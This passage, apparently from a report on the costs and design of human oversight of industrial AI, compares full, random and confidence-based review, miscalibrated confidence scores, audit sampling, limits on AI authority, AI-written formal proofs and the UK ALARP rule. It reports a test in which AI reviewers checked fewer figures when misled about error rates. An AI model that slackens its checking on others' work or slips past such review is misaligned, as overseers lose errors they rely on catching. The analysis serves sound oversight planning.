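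At 53 per cent, the company in the example would gain about €61,000 a year, and at 27 per cent it would roughly break even. Selective review is better than full review if the least certain tenth holds more than about 40 per cent of the errors. A company can check this on its own past outputs before it decides, if it knows which were wrong.

The company could also spend some of the time it saves on more careful review. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the reviewer finds the same share of the remaining errors each minute. A reviewer who finds 60 per cent of the errors in six minutes would then find 60 per cent of the rest in the next six, for a total of 84 per cent. After 20 minutes, the total would be about 95 per cent.

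| What reviewers check | Hours a year | Errors caught | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output, 6 minutes each | 2,000 | 24 | €30,000 |
| Random 10%, 6 minutes each | 200 | 2 | −€42,000 |
| Least certain 10%, 6 minutes each | 200 | 17 | €102,000 |
| Least certain 10%, 20 minutes each | 667 | 27 | €173,000 |

Reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each uncertain output catch more errors than they would by looking briefly at every output, and they take a third of the total time. The last row is probably too favourable, because reviewers can't detect some errors however long they look. But it suggests that a company should test longer reviews of fewer outputs before it hires more reviewers.

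In the same model, if the company's output doubles to 40,000 and it adds no reviewers, they have only three minutes for each item and catch 37 per cent of the errors. They catch 29 errors instead of 24, but miss 51 instead of 16. Managers see only the caught errors, so review may appear to be working slightly better. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this argument about AI output in general, and cites evidence from patent offices. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

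Reviewers also check less when they overestimate the AI. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers that compared draft briefs with company filings. When Lijo told them that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. In Lijo's model, underestimating the error rate tenfold costs nearly five times as much as overestimating it tenfold, as long as errors are common enough that checking is worthwhile under either estimate. A company that is unsure of p should therefore choose a high estimate.

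### When confidence scores are wrong

Selective review depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Chow's rule also needs the AI's confidence scores to be accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

If a model's confidence scores are too low, reviewers waste time checking correct answers. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies defects on steel surfaces and sends an image to a person if its confidence is below 90 per cent. The developers chose this threshold during prototyping and did not search systematically for a better one. In a test on 270 images, the system sent 237 (88 per cent) to people, although it had classified all but two correctly. A threshold of 60 per cent would have sent them only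 14 images, including both errors, but two errors are far too few to show where the threshold should be.

Overconfident scores are more dangerous because errors can go unreviewed. In Yu and colleagues' study, Chow's rule sent 31 per cent of days to a reviewer at the site where they had trained the model. It was the cheapest method there, costing less than a more elaborate estimate of the model's errors. When they applied the same model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34 to 83 per cent of days, but Chow's rule sent only 8 to 36 per cent of days for review. It was not the cheapest method at any of the ten stations, and at eight of them reviewing all days would have been cheapest.

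Yu and colleagues simulated their reviewers, so the study can't show how well people would have done, but it does give a minimum standard. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI on the cases they review, which at the original site meant at least 93 per cent of the time.

A plant that moves a model to a new production line is in the same position as Yu and colleagues at a new river station. It should review everything, or keep the AI from acting, until local data show that low scores identify the errors. Even small changes in conditions may make a model less accurate. When developers of the steel-surface system blurred the images, changed their brightness and added noise, its accuracy fell from 99 per cent to 88 per cent under mild changes and 39 per cent under stronger ones.

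Suppose the company also keeps a continuing check on the confident outputs by reviewing 50 of them each week, chosen at random. This costs about €15,600 a year in wages. If a new camera makes 2 per cent of the confident outputs wrong, the sample will contain about one error a week, and reviewers will catch the first in about 12 days on average. Without the sample, the company would let through about seven such errors a week, at a weekly cost of €70,000, until somebody complained.

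The sample is much weaker evidence that the confident outputs are safe to skip. Lijo shows that, to be 95 per cent sure the error rate is below a given threshold, a company must check about 3 divided by that threshold outputs and find no errors. For a threshold of 0.13 per cent, that is about 2,250 outputs. In the example, the confident outputs contain one error in 1,500, which is below the threshold, but a sample of 2,250 would still contain at least one error 78 per cent of the time, and the company would have to continue checking. The checks also have to be more thorough than ordinary review, because a reviewer who misses 40 per cent of errors will make some bad samples look clean.

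### Reducing the need for review

Making errors less harmful may cost less than catching them. There seem to be no published figures for how much industrial companies save this way, so the estimates here are part of the same invented example.

**Narrower authority.** Suppose the company limits the AI's actions so that an error costs €2,000 on average instead of €10,000. Without any review, the 40 errors then cost €80,000 a year. The best review in the table costs about €227,000 a year, including the remaining errors. Narrowing the AI's authority is therefore the better choice if the lost performance is worth less than €147,000 a year. Google made this kind of trade when it narrowed its cooling AI's operating range.

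Limits also protect against errors that nobody has thought of. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes work in which the AI company Anthropic looked for unnecessary access to sensitive code instead of for individual bugs. Anthropic reasoned that removing such access reduces the risk from every unknown flaw in that code at once. A valve that cannot open beyond a safe point similarly protects the plant from any command to open it further, whether the command comes from a bad model, a tired operator or an attacker.

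**Read-only connections.** If the AI can read the plant's data but can't send commands, a person has to carry out its advice. At one minute each, entering 20,000 recommendations a year by hand takes 333 hours and costs €20,000, though the company saves the cost of protecting a control connection from attackers. The person may type in a number without checking it, so the company should not assume a 60 per cent catch rate from this step. Manual entry is also impractical where the AI needs to act every few minutes.

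A simpler, more readable model may take less time to check. If it cut each review from six minutes to three with the same catch rate, full review would cost €60,000 less a year. Because reviewers miss 40 per cent of errors, each additional error costs the company €4,000 on average. The simpler model could therefore make up to 15 more errors a year, 55 instead of 40, before it became more expensive.

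If five AI systems shared oversight tools and split the €50,000 of fixed costs equally, each system's share would be €10,000, and full review would break even at a catch rate of 42 per cent instead of 52. This saving depends on the systems being similar enough to share thresholds, screens and training. One bad update to a shared tool could also stop the monitoring of all five.

### Proofs written by AI

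Some assurance work has become much easier now that AI systems can write mathematical proofs about software. In formal verification, an engineer states exactly what a program must or must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the program complies. Unlike tests, which cover only the cases somebody tries, a proof covers every case within its assumptions.

Until recently, few companies could afford a machine-checked proof of their software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, and the proof for a compiler called CompCert took about three. At €100,000 a year for each engineer, seL4's proof would cost about €2 million.

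Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster approach. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude worked on the compiled code, which is the form a processor runs, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from a Google project that tests open-source software, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

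In an industrial plant, such proofs are probably best suited to the small programs on which safety depends, such as the monitor and switching logic in a Simplex system. For the water tank described earlier, a proof could show that the software always closes the inlet when the gauge reads 4.72 metres or more, whatever the AI requests. Engineers would then need fewer tests of that code, and the company could justify giving the AI more freedom below that level.

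The proof would not show that the gauge is accurate, that the valve closes in 20 seconds, or that 4.72 metres is the right level. If an engineer had calculated 4.80 by mistake, the software could provably switch at 4.80 and the tank would still overflow. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that people must first write down how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

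Such proofs can also cover only narrow properties. One of Anthropic's results is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for one type of chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program that meets this standard can still send the wrong command to a pump.

The proof's guarantee also depends on the software that runs the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a data-compression program that had been proved correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The test found a memory bug in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run.

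Proofs also need maintenance. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code whose proof had worked seven years earlier but failed with the latest version of the proving tool, although the code had not changed. Ochem, who works for AdaCore, a vendor of such tools, estimated that the repair would take several days and gave it to an AI agent. If agents can do such repairs reliably, the cost of maintaining proofs should fall too.

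A company still has to review what a neural network decides. Proving that an inspection model finds every scratch would require an exact mathematical definition of how a scratch looks in an image, and a company with that definition might not need the model. Cheaper proofs therefore help most where a company can use simple rules to limit what an AI can do, and much less where safety depends on the AI's own judgement.

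### Rare disasters

The net-benefit formula works best for errors that happen often enough for a company to count them. Suppose its AI could also cause an accident costing €50 million. If the chance were 1 in 10 million per output, this would happen about once in 500 years, and preventing 60 per cent of such accidents would be worth €60,000 a year. The same reduction would be worth €600,000 a year if the chance were 1 in a million, and €6,000 a year if it were 1 in 100 million.

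Those three figures would lead to different decisions, and the company can't tell from its records which is right. It would need about 1,500 years of accident-free operation to be confident that the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Layer of protection analysis can give an estimate, but it may be wrong by a factor of ten.

An average is also misleading if the company would not survive the accident. A loss of €50 million once in 500 years averages €100,000 a year, which a medium-sized manufacturer might be able to pay. But the accident could happen in any year, and losing the full €50 million at once could bankrupt the company. Insurance can help cover the financial loss, but it can't undo the deaths or the pollution.

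Selective review could even make disasters more likely to get through, because reviewers don't check the AI's high-confidence outputs. If the worst errors come from a stuck sensor that makes everything look normal, they will be among those outputs. A company should therefore use physical limits or independent shutdown systems to prevent the disasters it can foresee, and use the formula to decide how much to spend on ordinary errors.

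### Benefits the formula leaves out

Review can be worth more than the savings from the errors it catches. Engineers can learn from those errors where the model is weak. If that helped them cut the AI's errors from 40 to 30 a year, the company with full review would save another €40,000, more than the net benefit in the first calculation. Reviewing also gives staff practice in judging the process themselves, and leaves a record for investigators after an accident. The formula also leaves out some costs, such as the cost of delays while outputs wait for a reviewer.

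L is also usually too low if a company counts only its own losses. A chemical release may harm neighbours who never receive compensation, and a power cut costs customers far more than the utility loses in sales. Managers have no financial reason to include these losses in L unless a regulator or court makes them.

The most serious objection is that L may include deaths. A company that enters a sum for a worker's life could conclude that an accident is cheaper than the safeguard that would prevent it. The usual defence is that anyone with a limited safety budget already puts an implicit price on lives, and that stating the price makes decisions more consistent. Regulators' figures are also meant for small reductions in risk shared among many people, not for the life of a known person. This defence is reasonable for a government choosing between two safety programmes for the same public, but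 much weaker for a company, which keeps the savings while its workers bear the risk.

### The UK's rule on gross disproportion

UK law deals with this problem by weighting the comparison in favour of safety. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety engineers usually call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the test from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

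The article *ALARP* contrasts the UK rule with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which a company should buy a safeguard only if it costs no more than its benefit is worth. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a fatal accident from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 200, and the company values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is then worth £10,000 a year. If the safeguard costs £15,000 a year, the company should not buy it under ordinary analysis, but the UK rule would probably require it.

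HSE has no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, but it gives some rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, costs of up to three times the benefit may still be proportionate. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. The company might therefore have to spend up to £30,000 a year on the safeguard if the risk were to workers, or £100,000 if it were a high risk to the public. HSE also quotes a judge's remark that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

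Other parts of HSE's method also favour safety. HSE discounts future costs at 3.5 per cent a year but health and safety benefits at an effective 1.5 per cent, because it assumes that people value safety more as they become richer. Over ten years, a safety benefit of £10,000 a year therefore counts as about £92,000 instead of £83,000. The sacrifice includes operation and maintenance as well as installation (Ministry of Defence, 2019), so a company can count its reviewers' wages. But HSE will not consider a company's size or finances, so a small manufacturer can't argue that it is too poor to protect its workers.

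HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis as a company's only argument for leaving a measure out, and expects the company to start from established good practice. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* allows a company to depart from relevant good practice only if the alternative is clearly at least as effective. If good practice for a press is a guard that stops it when a hand comes near, the company can't replace the guard with an AI and a part-time reviewer just because the formula gives a higher net benefit. HSE also expects a company to vary its assumptions when it argues that a measure costs too much. A conclusion that holds at a catch rate of 60 per cent but reverses at 50 would not be convincing.

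HSE's rule of thumb could change the decision about selective review. Reviewing the 18,000 confident outputs would cost €144,000, twice the €72,000 in losses it would prevent. The company can reasonably skip this review if the losses are scrapped parts. But if they are injuries to workers, a UK company would struggle to justify skipping it, because a ratio of 2 is within HSE's threshold of 3.

The company could still look for a cheaper way to protect its workers. If it fitted a physical limit that cut the harm from each error by four-fifths, reviewing the confident outputs would prevent only €14,400 of harm for the same €144,000. That cost-to-benefit ratio of 10 is well above the rule of thumb for workers, so the company would have a much stronger case for leaving out the review. Its workers would also be safer with the limit alone than with the review alone.
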